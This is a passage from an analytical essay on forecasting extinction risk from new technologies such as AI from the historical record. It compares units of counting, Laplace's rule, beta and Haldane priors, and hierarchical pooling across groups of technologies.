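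Freitas-Groff's class was threatening inventions, meaning those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, rather than general-purpose technologies. It can include a weapon with only one use, but it excludes any general-purpose technology that never looked dangerous. This class is arguably closer to what people want to know about AI, which is how often frightening inventions turn out to be fatal. Its weakness is that Freitas-Groff had to judge which inventions would have looked frightening, and he acknowledges that this is subjective.

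He worked from a timeline of historic inventions and counted in three ways. First, he counted each invention for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Second, he counted only distinct categories of these inventions, so that a series of improvements on one device would not inflate the total. Third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening.

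Freitas-Groff turned each count into an estimate using a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a distribution over an unknown probability that puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Winkler and colleagues explain that a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries the same information as having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials, so this prior is equivalent to having seen half an extinction in one trial. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which he writes as 1/(2 + 2*n*). He also calculated a 99% bound for each count, as 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

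His results for the chance of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention are below. The numbers of inventions are the ones his formulas imply.

| What he counted | Implied number | Estimate | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual threatening inventions | About 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of threatening inventions | About 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Threatening inventions, inferred from today's emerging technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

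His weighted average of the three estimates is 3.9%, or 2.8% if he uses a geometric mean, which gives less influence to the high values. Both are close to the 3.8% that Laplace's rule gives for the 24-item list, but this is a coincidence, since his formula gives 2% for 24 technologies.

All three estimates use the same prior and a record of zero extinctions, so the tenfold difference between them comes entirely from the number of inventions counted. Anyone who quotes only one estimate therefore accepts its count of inventions that each gave humanity an independent chance to die out, which is dozens for the 0.6% and about seven for the 6.3%.

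Freitas-Groff suggests treating even the estimates as a kind of upper limit. He thinks they are too high because they start from a 50/50 prior and ignore other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The first reason is good, since hardly anyone would have given a new invention an even chance of ending humanity. The second is weaker, because for most of those years people had none of the inventions he is worried about.

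He also uses "upper limit" to mean that his best guess would be lower than 6.3%. Readers could easily confuse this with a statistical bound, the highest risk compatible with seven harmless inventions, which is 48.7% at 99% confidence. His label for the statistical bounds, "99th percentile", is confusing too, because his formula ignores his prior and gives the risk at which a clean record would have had a 1% chance. The 99th percentile of his actual posterior is lower, at about 30% for nine categories compared with the 40.1% he gives.

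He repeated the exercise for extinction within ten years of an invention and got estimates of 0.5% to 5.9%, slightly below the fifty-year figures. They are lower only because he divided by more inventions. The ten-year formulas imply larger counts, of about 91, 10 and 7.5, presumably because more inventions have been around for ten years than for fifty. The estimates therefore don't show when in a technology's life a catastrophe is likely to happen, and the small gap between the two sets is not evidence that nearly all of the danger comes in the first decade.

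## Choosing the unit of counting and the exposure time

So far, each technology has counted as one trial, whether people have used it for ten thousand years or for thirty. This assumes that all of a technology's risk comes when it is introduced. Other units rest on other assumptions, and the choice of unit can move the estimated risk for the next century from about 1% to about 90%, even though humanity has survived every technology so far.

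### When the danger arises

*State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in some situation, and it adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The page credits the distinction to Bostrom and suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

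Treating a step risk as a state risk can greatly exaggerate the long-run danger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If humanity faced that risk every century, it would have only a 16% chance of avoiding one over the next ten centuries. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a forum post about extrapolating forecasts, objects that most of Ord's figure comes from AI, which is a step risk, so it would be wrong to extend the figure this way.

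It is debatable whether AI is purely a step risk. It is one if the main danger is that people lose control of the first very capable systems. But if the main danger is misuse, which could happen in any given year, AI is closer to a state risk, and counting a single trial per technology would be wrong.

Five units are in common use or easy to defend:

| Unit | What it assumes about the danger |
|---|---|
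| Technology | Each one is dangerous once, when people introduce it |
| Technology-year | Each technology in use is equally dangerous every year |
| Calendar year | The world is equally dangerous every year, however many technologies it has |
| Person-year | Danger rises with the number of people alive |
| Unit of economic output | Danger rises with how much people produce |

The truth could also lie between these. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total step risk unchanged, because people run the same experiments either way. But if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster progress does add risk. A plain count of technologies would then leave out an important factor, the pace at which they arrived.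 Three items on the 24-item list came into common use between AD 500 and 1600, and seven did in the 20th century alone.

### The toy model

A toy model on the Effective Altruism Forum makes it easy to compare units. It treats history as a series of *n* draws, none of which caused a catastrophe, and uses Laplace's rule to find the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *m*. After *n* clean draws, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next draw will also be clean. If it is, the chance for the one after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance that all of them are clean. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

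*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 10,000 years of invention without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of one in the next 100 years is 100/10,101, or about 1%. Starting the count at the Industrial Revolution leaves only 250 years without a catastrophe, which raises the estimate to 100/351, or 28%. Counting person-years instead of calendar years gives 62%, and counting economic output gives 90%.

When *n* is large, the result depends only on the ratio of future exposure to past exposure. A result of 62% means the next century will contain about 1.6 times as many person-years as the whole record, which is plausible if the record starts 250 years ago, when fewer than a billion people were alive. A result of 90% means the next century will produce nine times as much as the world did over the whole period on record.

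Steady growth can produce that ratio of nine in every century. If output has always grown at 2.3% a year and continues to, it grows tenfold in a century, and each century's output is nine times the total for all earlier history. The formula then gives 90% however long humanity has survived. Someone who made the same calculation in 1926, with a correct forecast of growth, would also have got about 90%. Surviving another century hardly changes this alarming answer, which is a good reason to distrust the method as a general estimate.

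Counting by output also assumes that a dollar of production is as dangerous in a rich world as in a poor one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can lower risk, because it speeds up the invention of safeguards and makes people willing to spend more on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from advanced AI, makes a milder assumption in one of its models, where the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth in consumption then raises the yearly risk by a constant amount each year. If we apply this pattern to 250 years of steady growth, starting from zero risk, the chance for the next century is 49%, which is closer to the calendar-year result of 28% than to the output result of 90%.

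Davidson faced the same issue in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which forecasts the arrival of AGI from the failure to build it between 1956 and 2020. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with trials based on researchers' working years, and 15% with trials based on computing power, although the last estimate also allowed for a later starting date. The second and third estimates were higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, which meant many more trials in the years ahead.

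Davidson counted percentage increases in these inputs, rather than each additional researcher or computation, because he didn't know even roughly how much effort AGI would take. In the toy model, the same change would make each trial a doubling of world output. If output grows at a constant percentage rate, doublings come at regular intervals, so counting them is the same as counting years, and the 90% falls back to about 28%.

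### Why finer steps change Laplace's rule

Anyone who chooses calendar time must still decide how finely to divide it. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists in an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Both use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that the next decade will also have none. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The answer approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

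They disagree because their priors differ. Laplace's rule starts by giving each trial a 50% chance of an event. Ada's trials were decades, so before looking at any records she gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. Byron's trials were years, which made his prior chance of a quiet decade only 1/11. Both priors followed from the length of the trials rather than from a deliberate choice.

Sevilla and Erdil suggest a formula that doesn't depend on the steps. If no event has occurred in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is:

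(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1)

After 250 years without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of avoiding one over the next century is 1/1.4, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe. The answer is the same whether we measure time in days or decades.

To derive the formula, they assume that events arrive at random at some unknown average rate λ, so that the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). A prior proportional to 1/λ is the only one that stays the same when the unit of time changes. Unfortunately, after a record with no events, this prior gives so much weight to rates near zero that it predicts there will never be one. So they go back to Laplace's rule and divide the *T* years into *N* steps. The chance of no events in the next *t* years is then

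(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *Nt*/*T* + 1)

and as *N* grows this approaches 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). A second derivation, from a simple version of a general theory of prediction, gives the same result.

The formula also works for records that contain events, which is useful for catastrophes short of extinction. After *S* events, the exponent becomes −(*S* + 1). Two catastrophes in 250 years would give a 36% chance of none in the next century. If the forecaster chose the start of the record because the first event happened then, that event doesn't count, and the exponent is −*S*.

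Step size matters little when the record is much longer than the forecast. In a comment on *An in-progress experiment*, a forum post that tests Laplace's rule on mathematical conjectures, one reader considers a conjecture unsolved for twenty years. The chance that someone solves it in the next year is 4.5% with yearly steps and 4.8% with monthly ones. Step size has little effect on the sunrise calculation for the same reason. It matters more when the record is short, as it is for many of the technologies most like AI.

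The formula removes the arbitrary steps, but its estimates are still pessimistic, like Laplace's, because it amounts to adding one imaginary catastrophe to the record. For a technology that people have used for three years, it gives a 97% chance of extinction in the next century, almost all of which comes from the imaginary catastrophe. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait before a catastrophe.

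### Technology-years on the 24-item list

A technology-year is one technology in use for one year. To count them for the 24-item list, we need a starting date for each item. Lipsey's dates are often ranges or whole centuries, so these are plausible choices within them:

| Technologies | Assumed start | Technology-years by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting | 8500, 8000 and 7500 BC | 30,100 |
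| Wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 3500, 3300, 2800 and 1200 BC | 18,900 |
| Water wheel, three-masted ship, printing | AD 700, 1450 and 1550 | 2,400 |
| Steam engine, factory system | 1770 for both | 510 |
| Railway, iron steamship | 1840 for both | 370 |
| Internal combustion engine, electricity | 1870 for both | 310 |
| Motor vehicle, mass production, airplane | 1900, 1910 and 1920 | 350 |
| Computer, lean production, biotechnology, Internet | 1950, 1960, 1975 and 1985 | 230 |
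| Nanotechnology | Not yet in common use | 0 |

The total is about 53,000. Since the oldest dates are uncertain by centuries, 50,000 is precise enough. The ten technologies that came before the steam engine account for 97% of the total, and the rest contribute about 1,800.

Dividing three by the exposure gives the 95% upper bound on the risk per technology-year. To convert this to a risk per century, we multiply it by the number of technology-years the century will contain. If the product *x* is large, we adjust it down to 1 − *e*^(−*x*), because humanity can die out only once. The best estimates below come from Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

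| | All items | Items since the steam engine |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-years in the record | 50,000 | 1,800 |
| 95% bound per technology-year | 0.006% | 0.17% |
| 95% bound for one technology over a century | 0.6% | 15% |
| Best estimate for one technology over a century | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 95% bound for all of them together over a century | 13% | 90% |

The seemingly reassuring result in the first column depends on the assumption that danger is constant over time and equal across technologies. If so, a year of growing wheat in 5000 BC provides as much evidence about AI as a year of using computers. Few people would accept this if asked directly, yet more than half of the exposure comes from crops, livestock and smelting.

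The last row measures a different risk from the rows above it. The bound for a single technology covers 100 technology-years. If all 24 technologies remain in use, a century contains 2,400 technology-years, so a small risk per technology-year can still add up to a considerable risk for the world. The 0.6% figure is for one technology, and the corresponding figure for extinction from all 24 this century is about 24 times as high.

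If each technology counts once, Laplace's rule gives 3.8% for the next one. If the coming century brings seven new general-purpose technologies, as the 20th century did, the toy model gives 7/32, or 22%, for all seven together. For a single new technology, counting technologies gives a higher estimate than counting technology-years over the full list, but a slightly lower one than counting technology-years since the steam engine.

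### Unfinished trials

The three-masted ship is close to a finished trial, because steamships replaced it and ended whatever danger it posed as a means of transport. The Internet has been in common use for about forty years, so we can say only that it has been harmless for that long.

Some harms take decades to appear. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, but chemists did not discover until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A forecaster counting harmless inventions in 1950 would have included refrigeration, after twenty years without a known problem.

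A simple way to avoid this error is to decide how long a trial lasts and count only technologies in use for at least that long. On the dates above, a 50-year trial excludes the Internet and nanotechnology, leaving 22 items and raising the exact 95% bound from 11.7% to 12.7%. A 100-year trial also excludes the computer, lean production and biotechnology, leaving 19 items and a bound of 14.6%.

Counting only finished trials discards some information, because forty safe years are some evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous technology would cause extinction at a random time in its first century, with every year equally likely. The Internet has then completed about 41% of its trial, biotechnology 51%, lean production 66% and the computer 76%. Adding these fractions to the 19 finished trials gives about 21.3 trials, for a bound of 13.1%.

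Unfinished trials therefore make little difference for the whole list, but they make a large difference to anyone who thinks that only recent technologies resemble AI. Counting the computer, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology as four complete trials would give a bound of 53%. But if every technology of this kind were certain to cause extinction at some point in its first hundred years, the chance that it had not done so yet would be 24% for the computer, 59% for the Internet and 49% for biotechnology. Nanotechnology's hundred years would not have started. The chance that humanity was still alive would be the product of these, about 7%. Because this is above 5%, the record of these four technologies cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that every such technology is certain to cause extinction.

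Early years would count for even less if the danger grows with time. *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers "mounting" risk, which builds up gradually in the background. If the yearly risk starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the first 20 years of a century contain only 4% of the century's total danger, compared with 20% if the risk is steady. If all the danger comes when a technology is introduced, its trial is over almost immediately. Twenty years without an extinction could therefore count as a full trial, a fifth of one or a twenty-fifth of one. We cannot tell which from the record, because it contains no extinctions whose timing we could examine.

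### Matching the unit to the question

The best unit is one for which each additional unit adds about the same danger, whenever it comes. That depends on what could go wrong, so a forecaster should describe the danger before choosing how to count:

| Question | Unit | What to count in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will the introduction of AI cause extinction within 50 years? | Technology | Technologies that people have used for at least 50 years |
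| Will AI cause extinction during a given century of established use? | Technology-year | Years of use of comparable technologies |
| Will any technology cause extinction this century? | Calendar year | Years in which the world was similarly dangerous |
| Will someone deliberately use a technology to cause extinction? | Person-year | Years lived by people with access to such a technology |
| Will a by-product of industry cause extinction? | Output, or a physical quantity such as tonnes of gas | Everything produced so far |

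The forecast must cover the same kind of exposure as the record. Converting a risk per technology into a risk per century requires an estimate of how many technologies the century will bring, and converting a risk per technology-year also requires an estimate of how many will be in use. If the record starts in 1770 because earlier technologies were too different, the forecast should also exclude those earlier technologies from future exposure.

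If two units both seem reasonable, a forecaster can calculate an estimate with each and take a weighted average. Davidson did this for AGI, giving 30% of the weight to each of his three definitions of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then shifted weight away from the definitions under which AGI was more likely to have been built already, and his overall estimate was 8%. Averaging works for best estimates but not for upper bounds, because the average of two 95% bounds is not generally a 95% bound. A cautious forecaster should report the higher bound and state the assumption it depends on.

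## Choosing a prior and pooling different kinds of technology

The estimates so far use priors chosen mainly for convenience, such as Laplace's uniform prior and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) that Freitas-Groff used. The choice matters here because the record contains no events, whereas in most statistical problems a long enough record outweighs the prior. For the 24-item list, priors that statisticians regularly call uninformative give estimates from zero to 3.8%.

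### One formula for many priors

If a forecaster starts with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which amounts to *a* imaginary extinctions in *a* + *b* trials, the estimate after *n* harmless technologies is:

*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

With *n* = 24, this gives:

| Prior | Belief it expresses | Average risk before the record | Estimate after 24 technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 50% | 3.8% |
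| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | Risks near 0 or 100% are likelier than those in between | 50% | 2.0% |
| Beta(1, 99) | The risk is around 1% and almost certainly below 5% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | The risk is probably negligible, but it could be enormous | 1% | 0.04% |
| Limit as *a* approaches 0 | One harmless technology proves that the risk is zero | Depends on *b* | 0% |

When *n* is large, the estimate is roughly *a*/*n*, so doubling the number of imaginary extinctions doubles the estimate. The uniform prior gives about twice the estimate of the Jeffreys prior after 24 harmless technologies, and would still do so after 24 million. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, shows that this kind of influence from the prior is greatest when events are few and persists at every sample size. He recommends Beta(1/3, 1/3), which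 makes the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency. It gives 1.4% for the 24 technologies, but its main advantage doesn't apply here because no rate can be below an observed frequency of zero.

The last row of the table is not a usable estimate. A prior with *a* = 0 puts infinite weight next to zero, and without an event to offset this, the posterior is not a proper probability distribution. A prior with a very small *a* gives a proper posterior, but as Kerman points out, a single trial without an event can make someone who holds such a prior almost certain that the rate is tiny.

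The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because whether it is uniform depends on how one expresses the risk. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that a prior that is uniform over a rate is not uniform over the rate's square root. Suppose a forecaster puts a uniform prior on the chance that humanity survives all 24 technologies, rather than on the risk from each one. This is the same as a Beta(1, 24) prior on the risk per technology, and it lowers the estimate from 3.8% to 2.0%. Harold Jeffreys looked for priors that avoid this problem, and his rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5) for pass-or-fail trials. That prior still gives a 50% chance to risks above one half, which hardly anyone believes.

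Winkler and colleagues found that after 20 trials with no events, symmetric priors of this family can put the 95th percentile of the posterior anywhere from just above zero to 13.3%. They concluded that such an analysis cannot be called objective, and that people should use a prior they actually believe.

### The risk from the first technology

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both imply a 50% chance that the first technology on the 24-item list, the domestication of plants, would cause human extinction. The uniform prior also implies a 91% chance that one of the first ten technologies would do so.

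Davidson raised the same objection to using Laplace's rule to forecast AGI. He pointed out that the error persists after the forecaster has taken the record into account, because the record is then the only reason to doubt that the event will happen next.

His remedy, which he calls a semi-informative prior, is to set the first-trial probability from other evidence. A second input, the number of virtual successes, determines how quickly the estimate falls as clean trials accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes is *v*, the estimate after *n* clean trials is:

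1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

For extinction, a virtual success is an imaginary catastrophe, the *a* in Beta(*a*, *b*). After 24 harmless technologies, the estimates are:

| First-trial probability | 0.1 imaginary extinctions | 1 imaginary extinction | 10 imaginary extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

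In the bottom row, the record barely changes the estimate. The prior is equivalent to one extinction in 1,000 imaginary technologies, and adding the 24 real ones, none of which caused an extinction, lowers the estimate only to 1 in 1,024. A doubter who puts the risk from a new technology at 1 in 1,000 may be right, but that figure must come from something other than the 24 technologies.

The formula also explains why Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) give answers twenty times apart although both start at 1%. Beta(1, 99) includes one imaginary extinction, so it takes 100 harmless technologies to halve the estimate. Beta(0.01, 0.99) includes only a hundredth of one, so a single harmless technology halves it. Its 1% average comes mostly from a roughly 2% chance that the risk exceeds 10%, and each harmless technology makes that possibility much less credible. Davidson thinks such rapid learning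 makes sense only for someone who already knows that the task is either very easy or very hard, and he prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. That seems right for technologies too, because the harmlessness of wheat should not have halved anyone's estimate of the danger from steam engines.

Davidson chooses a first-trial probability by estimating it from several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. For AGI he used four, including famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, and settled on about 1 in 300 per year. Winkler and colleagues suggest asking for two figures, the average risk and a value that the true risk is 95% likely to be below. For the contrast agent, they set the second figure at five times the first, which gave a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. For a general-purpose technology, an average risk of 1% and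 a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3% give almost exactly a Beta(1, 99) prior.

The evidence for the prior must be separate from the record used to update it. A forecaster who starts at 1% because no technology has ever killed everyone, and then lowers the figure because none of 24 technologies did, has counted the same fact twice. Independent evidence could include how hard it is for any one cause to reach every inhabited island and mountain valley.

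A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut first trial. This objection is reasonable when the trials are years of AI research, which had no obvious beginning. It matters less when the trials are technologies on a list, because the first-trial probability can then mean the risk someone would assign to a typical technology on the list before learning what happened.

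### Allowing for a risk of exactly zero

With any ordinary beta prior, extinction is certain eventually if humanity keeps inventing general-purpose technologies. Even the most optimistic of these priors assigns zero probability to the view that such technologies cannot kill everyone. Augustus De Morgan, a nineteenth-century English mathematician, noticed a similar oddity in Laplace's rule. After 100 instances of a pattern, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all fitting it, which he said was "at variance with all our notions".

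Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the first specific alternative, in 1932. He reserved part of the prior for the possibility that exceptions never occur. Suppose we give a 50% chance to a risk of exactly zero and spread the rest uniformly, as Laplace did. The calculation for 24 technologies is then:

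1. If extinction is impossible, a clean record was certain. On the uniform prior, it had a chance of 1 in 25.
2. The record therefore favours impossibility by 25 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 25/26, or 96%.
3. The other 1/26 goes to the uniform prior, which gives the next technology a 1/26 chance of causing extinction.
4. The overall estimate is 1/26 × 1/26 = 1/676, or about 0.15%.

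If the prior chance of zero risk is *w*, the estimate is:

(1 − *w*)/((*n* + 2)(*nw* + 1))

Wagenmakers and colleagues give this version after correcting a slip in Haldane's paper. For 24 technologies, the result is 1.0% if *w* is 10% and 0.02% if *w* is 90%.

The gap between priors grows when the forecast covers many technologies. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next 25 will all be harmless, while Haldane's mixture gives 98%. Treating Laplace's 3.8% risk for the next technology as fixed and multiplying across all 25 gives only 38%. This is a mistake even under Laplace's prior, because 3.8% is an uncertain estimate of the risk, and each further harmless technology should lower it.

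The estimate of 0.15% supports the doubter less than it seems to, because it depends on comparing zero risk with a very weak alternative. The uniform prior has a mean risk of 50%, so almost any other alternative would have fit the record better. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for alternatives in which exceptions are rarer. If the other half of the prior is Beta(1, 99) instead, the record favours impossibility by only 1.24 to 1, and the probability of zero risk rises from 50% to 55%. The estimate is then 0.36%, more than twice as high, even though this forecaster initially expected far less risk.

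Haldane's approach was meant for general laws, such as the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A law like that either holds or fails, so it makes sense to give it a probability of its own. The claim that no general-purpose technology can cause extinction covers the wheel, biotechnology and inventions nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to see what would make it true of all of them. A forecaster can give the claim some probability, but one half is high.

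### When technologies differ in risk

All these calculations assume that every technology carries the same risk, which is false. A hierarchical model gives each technology its own risk and treats those risks as draws from a shared distribution. Evidence about one technology still affects the estimates for the others, but less than it would if all the risks were the same. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

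The shared distribution has an average, μ, and some amount of spread around it. If technology *i* has risk *p*ᵢ, its chance of being harmless is 1 − *p*ᵢ. Nobody knows *p*ᵢ, so we average over the shared distribution and get 1 − μ. If the outcomes are independent (an assumption that correlated technologies would break), the chance that all *n* are harmless is:

(1 − μ)^*n*

The way risk is spread across technologies does not affect the probability of the record. If every technology has a 2% risk of killing everyone, the chance of 24 harmless technologies is 62%. The chance is the same if one technology in fifty is certain to kill everyone and the rest are safe. The record is therefore not evidence for one of these worlds over the other, even if someone strongly believes that the first is more realistic.

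This is a general limit on pass-or-fail data. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) explains that *m* outcomes per unit reveal only the first *m* moments of the distribution of rates. The first moment is the average, and measuring the spread also requires the second. An example in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses a large collection of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and the rest one of each, almost all the coins must be close to fair. If each coin were flipped only once and about half landed heads, the coins could all be fair, or they could be an equal mixture of two-headed and two-tailed ones.

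Each technology has provided only one trial. Counting each year of use as a separate trial provides more outcomes, but if those years are all harmless, they fit the worrying pattern better. In that pattern, a few technologies are deadly and the rest are safe, rather than all being equally risky. If every technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, a given technology has a 37% chance of a harmless century. If instead one technology in a hundred kills everyone in its first year and the others never do, the chance is 99%.

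The 95% bound of 11.7% for the 24-item list is therefore a bound on the average. It is compatible with one general-purpose technology in nine being certain to cause extinction. With a uniform prior on the average, the hierarchical model gives 3.8% for the next technology, just as Laplace's rule does. That figure applies to a technology about which we know only that it belongs on the list. If we have reason to think a technology is of a rare, very dangerous kind, the list's average could greatly understate its risk.

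### Four groups of technologies

A forecaster can try to learn about different kinds of technology by putting similar ones together. Of the 24 items, 17 fit naturally into four groups:

- Energy: the water wheel, steam engine, internal combustion engine and electricity
- Transport: the wheel, three-masted ship, railway, iron steamship, motor vehicle and airplane
- Information: writing, printing, the computer and the Internet
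- Living organisms: domesticated plants, domesticated animals and biotechnology

Suppose all the technologies in a group share one risk, and the group risks are draws from a beta distribution with average μ. The strength of pooling, *c*, is the number of imaginary technologies that the shared average is worth in each group. A group with *m* harmless technologies then gets an estimate of *c*/(*c* + *m*) times the updated average. A small *c* lets groups differ greatly, and a large *c* forces them to be alike. With a uniform prior on μ, the results are:

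| Group | Harmless technologies | Weak pooling (*c* = 2) | Strong pooling (*c* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Transport | 6 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Information | 4 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Living organisms | 3 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| A new kind of technology | 0 | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Under strong pooling, grouping the technologies hardly changes the estimates, which all stay close to the 5.3% that Laplace's rule gives for 17 technologies. Under weak pooling, a group is likely to be either fairly safe or very dangerous, so a few harmless members are good evidence that the group is safe. But they are weaker evidence about other groups, and the estimate for a new kind of technology is 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the existing kinds. In the extreme case, where every group is either perfectly safe or certain to be fatal, the 17 technologies count as only four trials, one per group, and the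 estimate for a new kind rises to 17%.

Each group has several members, so the record contains a little information about how much the groups differ. It favours weak pooling over strong by about 1.6 to 1, which is too little to settle the choice. Someone who thinks AI is an information technology like printing would prefer weak pooling, because it gives them a lower figure. The same model gives a higher figure to someone who thinks AI is something new, so the two disagree mostly about which row AI belongs in.

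### Practice from small medical trials

Medical statisticians face a milder form of this problem when they combine a few small trials of a treatment for a rare disease. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis*, Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020) compared twelve priors for how much the treatment's effect varies between trials. They warn that with few, small trials, estimating this variation can quickly become infeasible, and the results then depend heavily on the prior.

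One of their examples combines three trials of immunoglobulin for a rare nerve disease, with 36 patients in total. Seven patients improved on the treatment and two on the placebo. The central estimate was that treatment multiplied the odds of improvement by between about 10 and 26, depending on the prior for the variation between trials. A forecaster with one outcome per technology and no extinctions has less data than this, and should expect the estimate to depend even more on the prior.

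In simulations, Pateras and colleagues got the most reliable results from priors that favoured small differences between trials without ruling out large ones. For technologies, this would mean treating them as broadly similar while leaving room for a few that are much more dangerous. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (Günhan, Röver and Friede, 2018) recommends a weakly informative prior for the treatment's overall effect, meaning one that gives little weight to absurd values but otherwise has little influence on the estimate. In the paper's simulations, this prior reduced bias and shortened the uncertainty intervals, which still contained the true value about as often. Beta(1, 9) would be a comparable choice here. Its mean is 10%, which is still pessimistic, and falls to 2.9% after 24 technologies without a catastrophe.

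Both papers also avoid the older practice of adding a constant, often one half, to any count of zero so that the usual formulas work. Adding half an extinction and half a survival to the 24 technologies gives 0.5/25, or 2.0%. This is the same estimate the Jeffreys prior gives, so a forecaster who adds the halves for convenience is using that prior without saying so.

### Reporting how much depends on the prior

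Readers need to see when different reasonable priors give different answers. One way to show this is to state only the part of the prior that someone is confident about and calculate the worst estimate consistent with it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) does this for software that has run without failing. Suppose a forecaster is sure only that, before considering the record, the average risk per technology was 1%. After 24 harmless technologies, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1%. It stays at 1% if the prior puts all its weight on a risk of exactly 1%, because no record can change that. It falls to 0 if the prior gives a 1% chance that every technology is fatal and a 99% chance that none is, because the first harmless technology rules out the first possibility.

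The record is more informative under a different starting belief. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is at most 1% and has no view about the remaining 10%, their average estimate of the risk could be as high as 10.9% before considering the record. After 24 harmless technologies, it can be at most about 1.2%. If the risk is the same for every technology, the record is therefore good evidence against very high risks that the forecaster couldn't previously exclude.

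Another approach is to work backward from the conclusion to the prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes finding the borderline prior, at which a decision would change, and asking an expert whether it is plausible. If the prior includes one imaginary extinction, a doubter who claims that the risk from the next technology is below 1% must accept a first-trial probability below 1 in 76. A claim that the risk is below 0.1% requires a first-trial probability below 1 in 976. The doubter can then argue for that starting probability directly.

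Winkler and colleagues advise people to report the whole posterior candidly instead of giving a single cautious figure. A forecaster who starts with Beta(1, 99) could report an average risk of 1% before the record and 0.8% after it, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 2.4%. The report should add that Laplace's prior would have given 3.8%, and that starting with even odds that the risk is zero would have given 0.36%. It should also explain that these figures are for a typical general-purpose technology, and give a separate estimate under weak pooling if the next one may be a new kind.

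## Correcting for technologies that are not separate trials

The 95% bound of 11.7% for the 24-item list depends on counting every technology as a separate chance for humanity to die out. That count has three problems: some of the technologies made others possible, all of them arrived under similar conditions, and the danger may have changed over 10,000 years.

Electricity is the clearest case of one technology enabling others, since the computer and the Internet both depend on it. Bekar and colleagues also link electricity to the car. Once each machine in a factory had its own electric motor, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a central drive shaft. This helped lead to Ford's assembly line, where the family car was first mass-produced. Electricity, mass production, the motor vehicle, the computer and the Internet are five entries on the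 list, but, as with steam, a danger from electricity itself could have appeared in any of them.

Shared conditions are a broader problem because they affect even otherwise unrelated technologies. All 24 came into use on one planet, among people spread over several continents, under governments with broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. Most had limited destructive power. If these conditions kept the railway from killing everyone, they probably did the same for printing.

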